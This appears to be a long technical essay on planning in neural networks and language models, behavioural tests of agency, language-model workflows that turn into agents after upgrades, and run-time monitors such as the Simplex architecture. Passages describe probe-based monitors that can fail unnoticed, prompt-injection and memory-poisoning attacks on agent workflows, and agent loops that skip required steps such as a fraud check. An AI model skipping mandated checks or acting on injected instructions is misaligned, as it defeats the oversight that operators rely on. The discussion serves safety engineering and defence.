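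Jenner and colleagues tested whether Leela looks ahead or only recognises promising patterns on the current board, such as a knight attacking two pieces. To exclude anything that simple pattern recognition would catch, they chose alterations that barely affected a weaker network. They also found attention heads that follow the way particular pieces move. When a puzzle's third move was a rook move, for example, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information away from the rook's future square. This kind of block lowered the log-odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. That is hard to explain unless the network was computing what the piece would do after it reached that square.

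Jenner and colleagues claimed that Leela looks ahead along one line of play, but did not test whether it compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found some evidence that it does. In puzzles with two good lines, disturbing the squares of one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh seemed close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. The mechanism varied a good deal with the type of position. For example, the head in the twelfth layer mattered much more when the opponent replied by capturing on the square of the first move than it did otherwise.

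Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, approached chess from the other direction. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish, a conventional engine that searches, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and used the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing on one machine. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates. To play, a short program asks the network to score each legal move and picks the highest:

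best move = argmax over legal a of Q̂(s, a),

where Q̂(s, a) is the network's estimate of the chance of winning after move a in position s.

The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had occurred in training, which rules out memorising positions as the explanation. The method has a weakness in completely won positions, where many moves score close to 100%. Because the network has no record of its earlier choices, it can switch between ways of winning without finishing any of them. Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions.

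"No explicit search" describes the program around the network. Ruoss and colleagues did not examine what the network computes internally. They found that, among smaller versions with equal numbers of parameters, one with eight layers solved 79.5% of test puzzles and one with two layers solved 54.7%. One might expect depth to help if the network computes its answer in stages.

Leela's network also learned from search, because its training target was the share of a tree search's visits that went to each move. A network can therefore acquire look-ahead by learning to imitate a search, and amortised planning and internal search can occur in the same weights. Neither completely replaces an outside search. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, Leela's policy network alone had a rating of 2292, while Leela had a rating of 2858 when both its networks guided a tree search of 400 simulations.

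### Rhymes in language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To write the second line of a rhyming couplet, it could improvise until near the end of the line and then look for a rhyme, or it could choose the rhyme first and then write words that lead up to it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes both strategies and how Anthropic's researchers distinguished between them in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025.

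Researchers gave a language model the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model had produced any of the second line, its activations already contained patterns associated with "rabbit" and "habit". Without intervention, the model ended the line with "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, it ended with "a powerful habit". Similar edits at other positions did not have this effect. The ending therefore depended on a pattern present before the line's first word, which would not be the case if the model chose its rhyme only on reaching the end of the line.

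The last word might still have changed without affecting the words before it. *What's the plan?* (2026) distinguishes forward planning, which is forming the goal, from backward planning, which is using that goal to choose the intermediate words. It counts planning as successful only if both occur. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested the intermediate words by steering models towards a different rhyme and measuring how soon the new line diverged from the original. In models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, steering changed the words leading up to the rhyme more than ordinary random sampling did. In models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters it did not, so the changes there could have been noise.

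Researchers disagree on how common such planning is. *What's the plan?* reports evidence of planning from steering experiments on 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used probes and patching on the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Their probes predicted the coming rhyme from the end of the first line in all three families, and more accurately in larger models. But patching at that point had a clear effect only in the largest Gemma model, with 27 billion parameters, where five attention heads carried about 90% of the effect. The other models kept using the rhyme word in the first line itself until they had to produce the rhyme.

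The methods may account for part of the disagreement. Steering adds a signal, and a model may respond to a strong signal that it doesn't normally use. Patching swaps in activations that the model produced on another couplet, so it better tests what the model ordinarily relies on. The patching results suggest that some large models do plan rhymes, but a successful probe is weak evidence that a particular model does. These plans fix only one word about a line ahead, whereas the Sokoban network's plans cover dozens of moves.

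### Judging by behaviour alone

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished two ways of predicting what a system will do. The physical stance is to work from its mechanism. The intentional stance is to treat it as having beliefs and goals and ask what it would do to achieve those goals. People use whichever is more helpful, usually the physical stance for planets and the intentional stance for animals.

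Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. They describe a device directly by its mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the function it optimises. Given some behaviour b, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent:

P(agent | b) = P(b | agent) P(agent) / [P(b | agent) P(agent) + P(b | device) P(device)].

Suppose an observer sees a robot cross the sixteen-cell yard in six moves and stop at G. If every list of six commands is equally likely under the observer's device hypothesis, the observed list has a probability of 1 in 4⁶, or 1 in 4,096. The agent hypothesis might be that the robot is heading for one of the yard's 11 other clear cells by a shortest route. Two shortest routes lead to G, so the observed one has a probability of 1/11 × 1/2, or 1 in 22. If the observer began with even odds, the probability that the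 robot is an agent is now 4,096/4,118, or 99.5%.

A thermostat is better described as a device, because the rule "switch the heater on below 19 degrees" predicts everything it does. The goal "keep the room at 19 degrees" predicts the same behaviour but requires an extra assumption about what heaters do to rooms. The outcome depends on which mappings the observer considers simple. Someone who considered the dozen lines of breadth-first search a simple mapping could call the robot a device too, so Orseau and colleagues present their definition of agency as relative.

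*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a causal test. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. If someone replaced a room's heater with a cooler, a thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, whereas a person operating the switch would soon stop doing so.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well a goal predicts a system's decisions. The observer first proposes a utility function U, which gives a number to each outcome. For every level of expected utility that a policy could reach, the method finds the most random policy that reaches it, which avoids assuming anything except the goal and the level of skill. The maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, of the observed policy π is the best prediction that any policy π′ in this set gives, compared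 with random guessing:

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log (1/|dom(D)|) ) ].

The sum runs over the decisions D. Pa_D is the information available at each decision, |dom(D)| is the number of options, and E_π is the average over the situations that π leads to.

Let U be 1 when the thermostat makes the right choice and 0 otherwise. A thermostat that is always right scores log₂ 2 = 1 bit per decision, the most possible with two options. If it were right 90% of the time, the best-fitting π′ would also be right 90% of the time, and the score would be

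0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 1 = 0.53 bits.

A thermostat that switched at random would score zero.

For the robot in the yard, let U be 1 if it reaches G within six moves. The robot makes six choices among four commands, so its score can be at most 12 bits. The best-fitting π′ gives equal probability to the two commands that start a shortest route, which lowers the score by 1 bit to 11. A robot with that one route stored in its code would also score 11 in this yard. Over many different yards, however, it would reach its goals little more often than chance, and its score would be far lower.

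The tests give these results for a thermostat, a hand-written search that replans before every move and a frozen network that always chooses the same moves as the search:

| Test | Thermostat | Search planner | Frozen network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | Possible, but no more helpful than the mechanism | Helpful | Helpful |
| Agent or device | Device | Agent, in the example above | Agent, in the example above |
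| Adapts if its actions have other effects | No | Yes, if its action model reflects the change | Depends on the change and on its inputs |
| MEG | 1 bit per decision | 11 bits for the yard | 11 bits for the yard |

The calculations by Orseau and by MacDermott and colleagues use only behaviour, so they cannot distinguish a search from a network with the same policy. An observer who wants to know whether the robot pursues a goal may see this as a strength. But an engineer who has to predict the robot's behaviour in an untested yard most needs to know whether it searches, and the calculations leave that out. Only the causal test gives different results for the two planners, and the difference depends on what counts as the system.

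### Does adaptation during training count?

Suppose a mechanic wires the robot's motors so that the "left" and "right" commands are swapped. A search planner with its old action model would command "right" at the start of the yard, run into the edge, replan and command "right" again. An engineer could fix this by correcting the entries for the two commands in the action model, without changing the search code. The frozen network has no such entries, so its engineers would have to relabel its outputs or retrain it.

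However, if the simulator's motors had been reversed throughout training, reinforcement learning would have produced a network that gave the opposite commands. The training process therefore passes Kenton and colleagues' test even when the finished network fails it.

There is a reasonable case for counting this. The network outputs "right" at the start because that command led towards the goal in training. A description that left out the goal would not explain why the policy has its form, and would poorly predict what it will do in a new yard.

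But a similar argument applies to the thermostat, whose designer would have wired it differently if heaters cooled rooms. If a system's origins count, then the thermostat, the robot with one stored route and nearly every other well-designed machine are agents, and the test no longer distinguishes agents from much else. It is clearer to specify whether the system being tested includes its training process. A network together with its training process adapts to the effects of its actions, but the same network may not adapt after deployment. An assessor who wants to know how it will respond to a wiring fault should test the deployed version.

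A network with frozen parameters can still adapt, though. Suppose it has a memory, and its developers reverse the motors in a random half of the training runs. It could learn to compare its first command with the robot's movement and reverse its later commands if the robot moved the wrong way. It would then pass this particular test without changing its parameters. The refund agent does something similar when an error message in its history changes its next request.

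*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) connects this kind of adaptation to what a system has learned. It describes a procedure that treats an optimal policy as a black box and records its decision under many mixtures of two conditions. The proportion at which the best decision changes gives information about the probabilities in the environment. By repeating this with other conditions, an observer can reconstruct causal relationships from the policy's choices alone. The argument assumes a policy that adapts optimally, which real networks only approximate. It still suggests that a planner that copes with a wide range of changes in what its actions do has learned a good deal about how those actions work, even if no one has found that knowledge in its weights.

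A company might also retrain its network on records from its robots and install the new version every month. Each version would be frozen, but over a year the service as a whole would adapt to the effects of its robots' actions.

### What this could add to a safety case

IEC 61508 and DO-178C do not require developers to determine whether a component plans. A network can steer into a pedestrian whether it plans or only reacts, so evidence of planning is not in itself a reason to accept or reject it. Such evidence is useful if it supports a claim about what the machine will do.

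Detecting how a network plans can show developers what to test. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2025 that the strength of a path in the Sokoban network's memory did not reflect length at all, even though training had penalised every step. The network usually took the shorter route only because that route connected a box to a target sooner. Knowing this, they made it take the longer of two routes. Developers of a delivery robot with the same quirk could add test scenes in which the shortest route is not the first to connect.

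The work on extra passes could lead to a timing requirement. If a network makes fewer irreversible mistakes after six idle steps, its developers can require those steps before its first irreversible action. An assessor can confirm the benefit by ordinary testing, without accepting any theory of what the network does during the idle steps.

Probes might also give early warning. A monitor that read a robot's intended path several seconds ahead could stop the robot before it turned towards the road. But the Sokoban probe for the player's own path predicted well despite having little connection to what caused the moves, and such a probe could fail unnoticed in unfamiliar conditions. Developers would have to validate the monitor as a separate safety component, and do so again after every retraining.

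A network may contain a sound algorithm that its output does not follow. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activations after each of Leela's layers into a choice of move, and found 8,648 puzzles that an intermediate layer solved but the final output got wrong. Nearly half of them led to checkmate. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found was also working in these puzzles. In 97% of these puzzles, the network's separate estimate of who was winning favoured the correct move over the one it chose.

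The late layers had shifted the choice towards safer-looking moves, usually away from a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues edited the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles, but it failed some it had previously solved. They also checked whether the training objective had caused the failures, and found that it would have put 93% of its weight on the correct move. A safety argument that assumes a network with a correct look-ahead mechanism will act on that mechanism's results would have failed thousands of times on these puzzles.

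The success rates are also too low to support most safety claims. Edits that succeed in 80% or 99% of constructed levels are strong evidence about how a network works, but even the lowest safety integrity level requires a continuously used function to have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. The explanations are incomplete too. The Sokoban network has only 1.29 million parameters and has been studied in this way more than almost any other planner, yet the researchers could not say what 21 of its 96 channels do.

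Failing to find planning proves even less, because a probe can miss a plan stored in a form its designers did not think of, and a patching experiment can miss one spread over many components. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the Sokoban network did not search. They revised that conclusion about a year later, without changing the network's weights.

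## How a language-model workflow can become an agent without a code change

Developers who call a language model over the internet may not see how it arrives at its answer, because it runs on the provider's servers. After an upgrade, a model that once returned a paragraph of text may run searches, execute programs and call other models before it returns a similar paragraph. The developers' code and the workflow diagram they drew from it stay the same.

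### A slot in the refund workflow

Suppose that in 2024 the online shop adds an investigation step to its refund workflow, for customers who say a parcel never arrived:

```
order  = look_up_order(message)
report = model("Find out what happened to this parcel",
               message, order, tools = hosted_tools)
label  = model("Answer approve, decline or refer", report, policy)
(then refund, decline or refer, as before)
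```

A hosted tool is one that the model's provider runs. The provider's software does the work that the shop's program did in the refund loop, and the shop's program waits for a single reply. The hosted tools here are web search, a sandbox where the model can run code it writes, and read-only access to the shop's order records.

The change then happens in these steps:

1. The 2024 model answers after one web search at most.
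2. The provider releases a new model. The shop changes one name in a settings file, or does nothing if it used a general name that always points to the latest version.
3. The new model receives the same request. Before answering, it generates a long passage of intermediate reasoning that lists possible explanations.
4. It reads the carrier's tracking page and finds that the parcel stopped at a depot. It searches for news of a strike there, looks up other orders to the same area and writes a short program to work out how late they were. After each result, the provider's software calls the model again, and the model's output determines the next tool.
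5. The model returns its report, and the shop's code passes it to the next step.

If the shop approves the refund, its code looks up the order, pays the customer and sends an email. When the old model made one search, it chose one of the four actions taken. If the new model makes 27 tool calls, it chooses 27 of the 30 actions, but every box and arrow in the developers' diagram is still correct.

Providers document this behaviour. In its guide, OpenAI describes the Responses API, introduced in March 2025, as an "agentic loop" in which a model can use several tools within one request. According to Anthropic's documentation for its web search tool, the model decides when to search and may search repeatedly before it replies. Developers can set a maximum number of searches.

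An upgrade cannot have this effect in a slot without tools, such as the one in the original refund workflow, because even a far more capable model could only return text there. The new model might judge requests differently. If it refers 30 of every 1,000 requests to staff and the old one referred 100, the shop will pay or refuse 70 more automatically, but the program will still have the same three paths. The hidden change requires either a slot with tools that the old model barely used or a slot that calls a vendor's complete service, to which the vendor can add tools without telling anyone.

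*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), writes an agent's policy as π(aₜ | hₜ), the probability of each action aₜ given the history hₜ of earlier actions and observations, and identifies π with the model's parameters. In this notation, the upgrade replaces π, while the shop's code still determines which actions are available in the slot.

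### How much work one call can contain

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time, where length means how long a human expert takes. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, runs each model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as

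P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 from March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 from December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 from August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. The last figure has a wide confidence interval, 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses harder tasks that METR has since introduced, and reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in November and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/3.6), or about ten, every year. A company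 that upgraded its model once a year would then get one that could handle tasks about ten times as long with each upgrade.

METR notes that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 27-hour horizon does not mean that the model runs for 27 hours. METR also measures the horizons on models running in a loop with tools, so they are relevant to a slot with hosted tools but not to a call that can only return text.

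A model still fails half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon, and calling it again may not help. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance, a workflow that tried up to three times would succeed on 87.5% of tasks. If the tasks split as METR found, and each attempt at a mixed task had a 50% chance, the workflow would succeed on only about 62%.

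Success rates on real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

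Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated to METR's scale are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measures on internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap partly to benchmarks that favour tasks a program can mark right or wrong. METR similarly warns that its own tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success.

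A step in a workflow is probably messier than a benchmark task but less messy than ordinary office work. Its developers have already defined its input and expected output, but the shop's records may contain errors, and perhaps nobody will ever find out whether the report on the parcel was right. Even by OpenAI's lower figures, one call can now do an afternoon of skilled work, whereas the calls in Anthropic's 2024 example of a chain wrote marketing copy and translated it.

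### When the sequence becomes fixed

Instead of a fixed graph, the shop could ask the model for a complete plan and have ordinary code carry it out. For one customer, the model might write:

```
1. order  = look_up_order(message)
2. parcel = track_parcel(order)
3. if parcel is "lost": issue_refund(order)
   otherwise:           open_staff_ticket(order)
4. email_customer(outcome of step 3)
```

The model writes this before any tool runs, so it uses names such as `parcel` for results it doesn't have yet. ReWOO, a research system from 2023, works similarly. A third possibility is the tool-calling loop, where the model in effect replans after every observation, as the delivery robot did.

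| Design | When the sequence becomes fixed | What people can inspect before the first action |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed graph with model steps | At design time between the steps, but during the run inside any step that has tools | The graph, and the tools and limits of each step |
| Plan written first, then executed by code | At run time, before the first action | The whole plan for this request, with names in place of results |
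| Loop that replans after each observation | One action at a time | The tools, the limits and the first proposed action |

Planning first is usually cheaper, because the program does not have to send the model a growing history before every action. Let the instructions and tool descriptions take b tokens, let each result add r tokens, and let the task need n tool calls. A loop calls the model n times to choose tools and once more for the answer, so the model reads

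(n + 1)·b + r·n(n + 1)/2

tokens in total. With b = 1,000, r = 500 and n = 10, that is 38,500 tokens. A planner reads 1,000 tokens to write the plan and, if it also writes the final answer, another 6,000 at the end. ReWOO's developers reported a similar saving, about fivefold, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, with slightly better accuracy. The difference in money is often smaller, because many providers charge less for text they have already processed.

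A plan contains only the branches its author thought of. If the tracking page reports that a neighbour took the parcel, the plan above opens a staff ticket, whereas a loop could write to the customer and suggest asking next door. If the carrier's website is down, the plan has no suitable branch. Developers can have the program stop and request a new plan in such cases, as Remote Agent's executive did when its repairs failed. People can then read each plan before it starts, but they can't know the full sequence of steps until the case is closed.

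The designs also differ in how visible the effects of a model upgrade are. When a better model writes the plan, any extra steps appear in the plan, where a person or a program can check them before they run. But if a step in the plan calls another model with its own tools, that model can take extra steps that the plan doesn't show, as in the shop's investigation step.

### Fixed workflows against agents on the same tasks

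In 2024 there was good evidence that fixed workflows could beat agents at repairing software. Researchers at the University of Illinois built Agentless, a program that handles every bug report in the same three stages. It narrows the search from files to functions to lines, generates several candidate repairs, and runs tests to choose among them. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real problems from Python projects, it solved 32% at an average cost of $0.70 per attempt. In their comparison, SWE-agent, a tool-calling loop using the same GPT-4o model, solved about 18% at roughly $2.50 per attempt. Each solved problem therefore cost about $2.20 with the fixed workflow and $14 with the agent.

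By January 2025, agents had overtaken the fixed workflow, at least for one newer model. When OpenAI released o3-mini, it reported that the model solved 39% of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of problems, with the Agentless workflow and 61% with internal tools for editing and debugging files step by step. The two tests used slightly different versions of the model, but that is unlikely to explain the 22-point gap. By mid-2025, the program around the model could be very small. Mini-SWE-agent, a loop of about 100 lines whose only tool is a command line, solved about 65% of the same benchmark with Claude Sonnet 4.

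A likely reason for the change is that the right next step in a repair depends on the result of the last one. Weak models often lost their way when run in a loop, and the fixed stages of Agentless prevented that. Stronger models do so less often, and fixed stages stop them from going back to look at another file when a test fails unexpectedly.

The case for fixed code is stronger when a task has a prescribed order. *Beyond Generalist LLMs* (Borman, Wandabwa et al., 2026) tested three systems on turning ten business processes, such as fulfilling an online order, into working software. Each process was drawn as a flowchart of 9 to 52 nodes. One system was a fixed pipeline that reads the flowchart, writes and tests a tool for each step, and assembles the result. The other two, the general coding agents Cline and Roo, worked out their own approach.

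| | Fixed pipeline | Cline | Roo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that produced working software | 85.5% | 85.5% | 73.0% |
| Tokens for each successful build | 55,000 | 1,044,000 | 1,502,000 |
| Average rounds of repair | 0 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Test runs with exactly the prescribed tool calls | 57.7% | 48.6% | 38.1% |

The pipeline and Cline succeeded equally often, but the pipeline used about a nineteenth of the tokens and its software followed the flowcharts more closely. All three systems produced the same kind of software, a tool-calling loop with the flowchart described in its instructions, so this comparison concerns how the software was built. The instructions to the coding agents ruled out a hard-coded solution.

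The last row of the table is therefore also evidence about loops. Each flowchart allowed only one correct path for a given input, and Borman and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed graph could have executed it. Even the best loops departed from that path in 42% of runs. The most common error was a missing tool call, and the loops from the general agents especially tended to answer as soon as they had enough information. Skipping a redundant lookup may be harmless, but a bank that has to check every payment for fraud cannot use software that might skip the check.

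The evaluation used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Current models would probably follow the flowcharts more closely, but ordinary code that implements a flowchart already follows it every time. As models have improved, agents have become a better choice than fixed pipelines for work where the steps depend on what earlier steps find, but not for work that requires a set sequence of steps.

### Workflows that models write

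Models can also write the workflow graph. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS), from 2024, used a language model to program new agents in Python. The system tested each design on sample problems and added it to an archive, which the model used when writing the next one. AFlow, from later that year, also represents workflows as code. It uses a tree search to choose which earlier design to modify, prompts a model for a change, measures the result and keeps the best workflow.

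When the search is over, developers can freeze the winning workflow and run it on every later request. The model has then done its planning at design time, and the shop runs a fixed program. Collision-avoidance software works similarly when a computer has calculated all of its advice before the flight. Reviewers can read the frozen graph as they would read one that a person wrote, and it limits which steps can follow which in the same way. But the models that its steps call can still be upgraded. If a step has hosted tools, an upgrade can change what happens inside it, just as in the shop's hand-written workflow.

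Other systems generate a new graph for every request. In *AutoRAS*, Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to do this by producing a sequence of up to 16 symbols. Some symbols stand for actions such as reasoning, filtering or refining an answer, and others connect the actions in sequence or in parallel. A compiler blocks any symbol that would make the graph invalid. The program then turns the finished sequence into a workflow and runs each step in order. AutoRAS is therefore a plan-then-execute design with a learned planner that works at run time. A person could read each graph before it ran, but not all the graphs the network might produce in the future.

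Its training reward for a sequence X is

R(X) = αu + ρ·r_ext + η·r_int − βc,

where u is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, r_ext and r_int measure resistance to attacks and to internal faults, c is the cost, and the Greek letters are weights. Training aims to make the probability of each sequence proportional to its reward. If two designs earn 0.9 and 0.6, the network should produce them in a ratio of three to two. Yue and colleagues chose this because quite different workflows may solve a problem equally well, and a method that looks for a single winner would discard good alternatives.

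The AutoRAS paper compares its method with AFlow and with MaAS, which, like AutoRAS, adapts its workflow to each request. All three used GPT-4o-mini, an older and inexpensive model. The accuracy figures are averages over four benchmarks, and the costs are for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| System | When it chooses the graph | Accuracy | Loss under attack | Cost of the design phase | Cost of running the test |
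|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow | Once, before use | 71.5% | 14.3 points | $2.21 | $0.25 |
| MaAS | For each request | 68.7% | 18.4 points | $0.24 | $0.09 |
| AutoRAS | For each request | 74.3% | 2.1 points | $0.33 | $0.33 |

AFlow spends about 90% of its budget before it answers the first real question, while AutoRAS spends half. After that, each pass through the test costs about 8 cents less with AFlow than with AutoRAS, so AFlow would become cheaper overall on the 24th pass. A company with a stable task and many requests might reasonably pay for AFlow's search once, but a company whose tasks keep changing might have to repeat the search before the savings covered its cost.

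The attacks included malicious instructions in the input, false information in an agent's memory, and misleading advice about tools. AFlow's frozen graph lost 14 points under these attacks, because harmful text can pass through fixed connections as easily as new ones. MaAS lost more, but AutoRAS, whose training rewarded resistance to attacks, lost very little. In this comparison, training mattered more than whether the graph was fixed in advance.

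Yue and colleagues also changed the underlying model. GPT-4o-mini answered 73.2% of the MMLU questions correctly in a single call and 83.0% inside AutoRAS workflows. DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger model, scored 83.0% in a single call, so changing the model raised the score as much as adding the workflow did. The workflow still raised the stronger model's score, to 90.8%.

### Architecture and behaviour

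Developers can reasonably defend the distinction between workflows and agents as a description of architecture. After the upgrade, the shop's code still looks up the order before the investigation and still issues a refund only if the label is "approve". A reviewer can confirm both facts by reading a few lines, and no future model will change them. If the developers put a human approval step before every refund above £500, the upgraded model cannot skip that step because it has no access to the refund tool. In Borman and colleagues' experiment, the loops often broke the prescribed order, which was only an instruction in their prompts.

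The opposing view is that the word "workflow" no longer tells anyone much about what a program will do. Before the upgrade, it told the shop's managers roughly how long a case would take, what it would cost and which sources the program would consult. None of this follows from the graph any more. A simple limiting case makes the objection stronger. Suppose the developers delete everything except one line:

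```
reply = model("Handle this request", message, tools = all_shop_tools)
```

This code has no loop and no branches, so its graph is a single box. But if the provider's software runs the tools and calls the model again after each result, the program does exactly what the refund agent did, including any repeated refunds. The only difference is that the loop runs on the provider's computer instead of the shop's.

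Anthropic's definition can handle this case because it classifies the one-line program as an agent. But the definition has to be applied to the whole running system, including the provider's part, and not only to the code in the developers' own files. The shop's larger program is then a workflow with an agent inside one step. In its documentation, Microsoft expects this arrangement to be common, though the shop is unusual in that nobody there decided to build it.

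The architectural view is therefore correct about the order of the steps and about any action that only the shop's code can take. For everything else, the managers need to know which tools each step has, whether those tools can change anything outside the program, how many calls the step may make, and which version of the model the program uses. They can limit surprises by specifying an exact version instead of defaulting to the latest, and repeating their tests on past cases before switching to another.

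A step can do harm even if its tools are read-only. The upgraded model cannot refund anyone from inside the investigation step, but it can include a customer's name and address in a web search. The old model could have done the same in its single search, but the new one makes 27 tool calls per case, so there are many more chances for a leak. The shop's own log would not show one, because it records only that the investigation step started and finished.

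## Checking the plan instead of certifying the planner

Developers who cannot show that a planner behaves well in every situation can instead certify a simpler checker that tests the planner's output before the machine acts on it. Checking is often much easier than planning. In the sixteen-cell yard, finding a six-move route takes a search, but checking one takes six look-ups on the map. The same checker works whether the route came from a search, a network or a person. Engineers call this run-time assurance when the check happens while the machine is operating.

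### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. It combines a complex controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor with a rule for switching between them. The Boeing 777 uses a similar scheme, according to *Certified Control* (2021). A complex controller optimises the aircraft's behaviour, while a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the earlier design's flight envelope.

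The monitor has to switch to the safe controller before anything goes wrong, so its designers need to know which states the safe controller can still recover from. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint. The recoverable states are a subset of the admissible ones. If the safe controller takes over in a recoverable state, all later states are recoverable too. A car one metre from a wall and heading towards it at 20 m/s is in an admissible state, because it hasn't hit anything, but not a recoverable one, because it can't stop in time.

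*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a switching rule that asks what would happen if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the safe controller ran from then on:

```
repeat at every control interval:
    command = complex_controller(state)
    next    = predict(state, command, one interval)
    if next is recoverable:
        apply(command)
    else:
        apply(safe_controller(state))
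```

Suppose the machine starts in a recoverable state. At each interval, either the complex controller's command leads to another recoverable state, or the safe controller takes over while the machine is still in one, so the machine never leaves R. This proof doesn't depend on how the complex controller chooses its commands, so it holds for a hand-written search, a frozen network or a program that issues random commands.

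*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a school of thought that would certify such systems by thoroughly verifying the monitor, the switching logic and the safe controller. Under TR 5469, a delivery robot's planner would then be at usage level C instead of A1, but its technology class would stay the same.

The proof assumes that the monitor and the safe controller run correctly, so designers have to protect them from the complex controller. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) ran a neural network and the safety software on one circuit board but in separate virtual machines, each with its own processors and memory. Only the neural network's virtual machine had internet access.

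### When to brake

Take a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Its safe controller brakes at 5 m/s², and half a second passes between the monitor's signal and the start of braking. With speed v, delay t and braking b, the distance it needs to stop is

vt + v²/2b = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres.

The recoverable states are those in which the gap is at least vt + v²/2b, so the monitor must act before the gap falls below 50 metres. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the vehicle covers 2 metres between checks, so the monitor must switch at 52 metres to be sure of acting in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* calculates the same kind of margin from how fast the state can change in one time step.

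Now suppose the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 4 m/s². The vehicle needs 10 + 50 = 60 metres to stop, but the monitor still waits until the gap is about 50. After the half-second delay, 40 metres remain, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at

√(20² − 2 × 4 × 40) = 8.9 m/s,

or about 32 km/h. The monitor, the switch and the safe controller have all worked as designed. The proof is still valid, but only for a vehicle that brakes at 5 m/s².

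The designers could instead assume a cautious braking deceleration of 2.5 m/s², which makes the stopping distance 90 metres. On a bend where the sensors reach only 50 metres ahead, the monitor would then have to limit the vehicle to 14.6 m/s instead of 20. The vehicle would take the bend about a quarter slower even on dry days, so that it could stop safely in the worst wet conditions.

### Two robots with monitors

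Nesti and colleagues had the same problem with a small rover in their laboratory's corridors. Its wheels slid on the smooth floor, so the team determined its stopping distances by experiment. Their monitor defines three zones around the rover. An obstacle in the outer zone limits the speed to 1.5 m/s, one in the middle zone limits it to 1 m/s, and one in the inner zone stops the rover until a person restarts it.

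In a normal run, the network drove the 20-metre course without triggering a stop. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle. They also simulated an attacker who doubled the network's speed commands. The rover began to weave, and the monitor repeatedly slowed it, but it finished the course without a stop. The researchers kept the side zones small because the corridor was only about 2 metres wide and larger zones would have caused many false stops.

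In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested Simplex on a wheeled robot designed for tasks such as delivering parcels along pavements. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of its planned path. Its safe controller was a conventional one that steered towards a point further along the path. They calculated the controller's recoverable states in advance, which took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each setting. On the robot, the monitor's check took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, within a control interval of 50 milliseconds.

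To imitate a faulty complex controller, they reversed its steering commands and measured how far the robot strayed before the safe controller brought it back:

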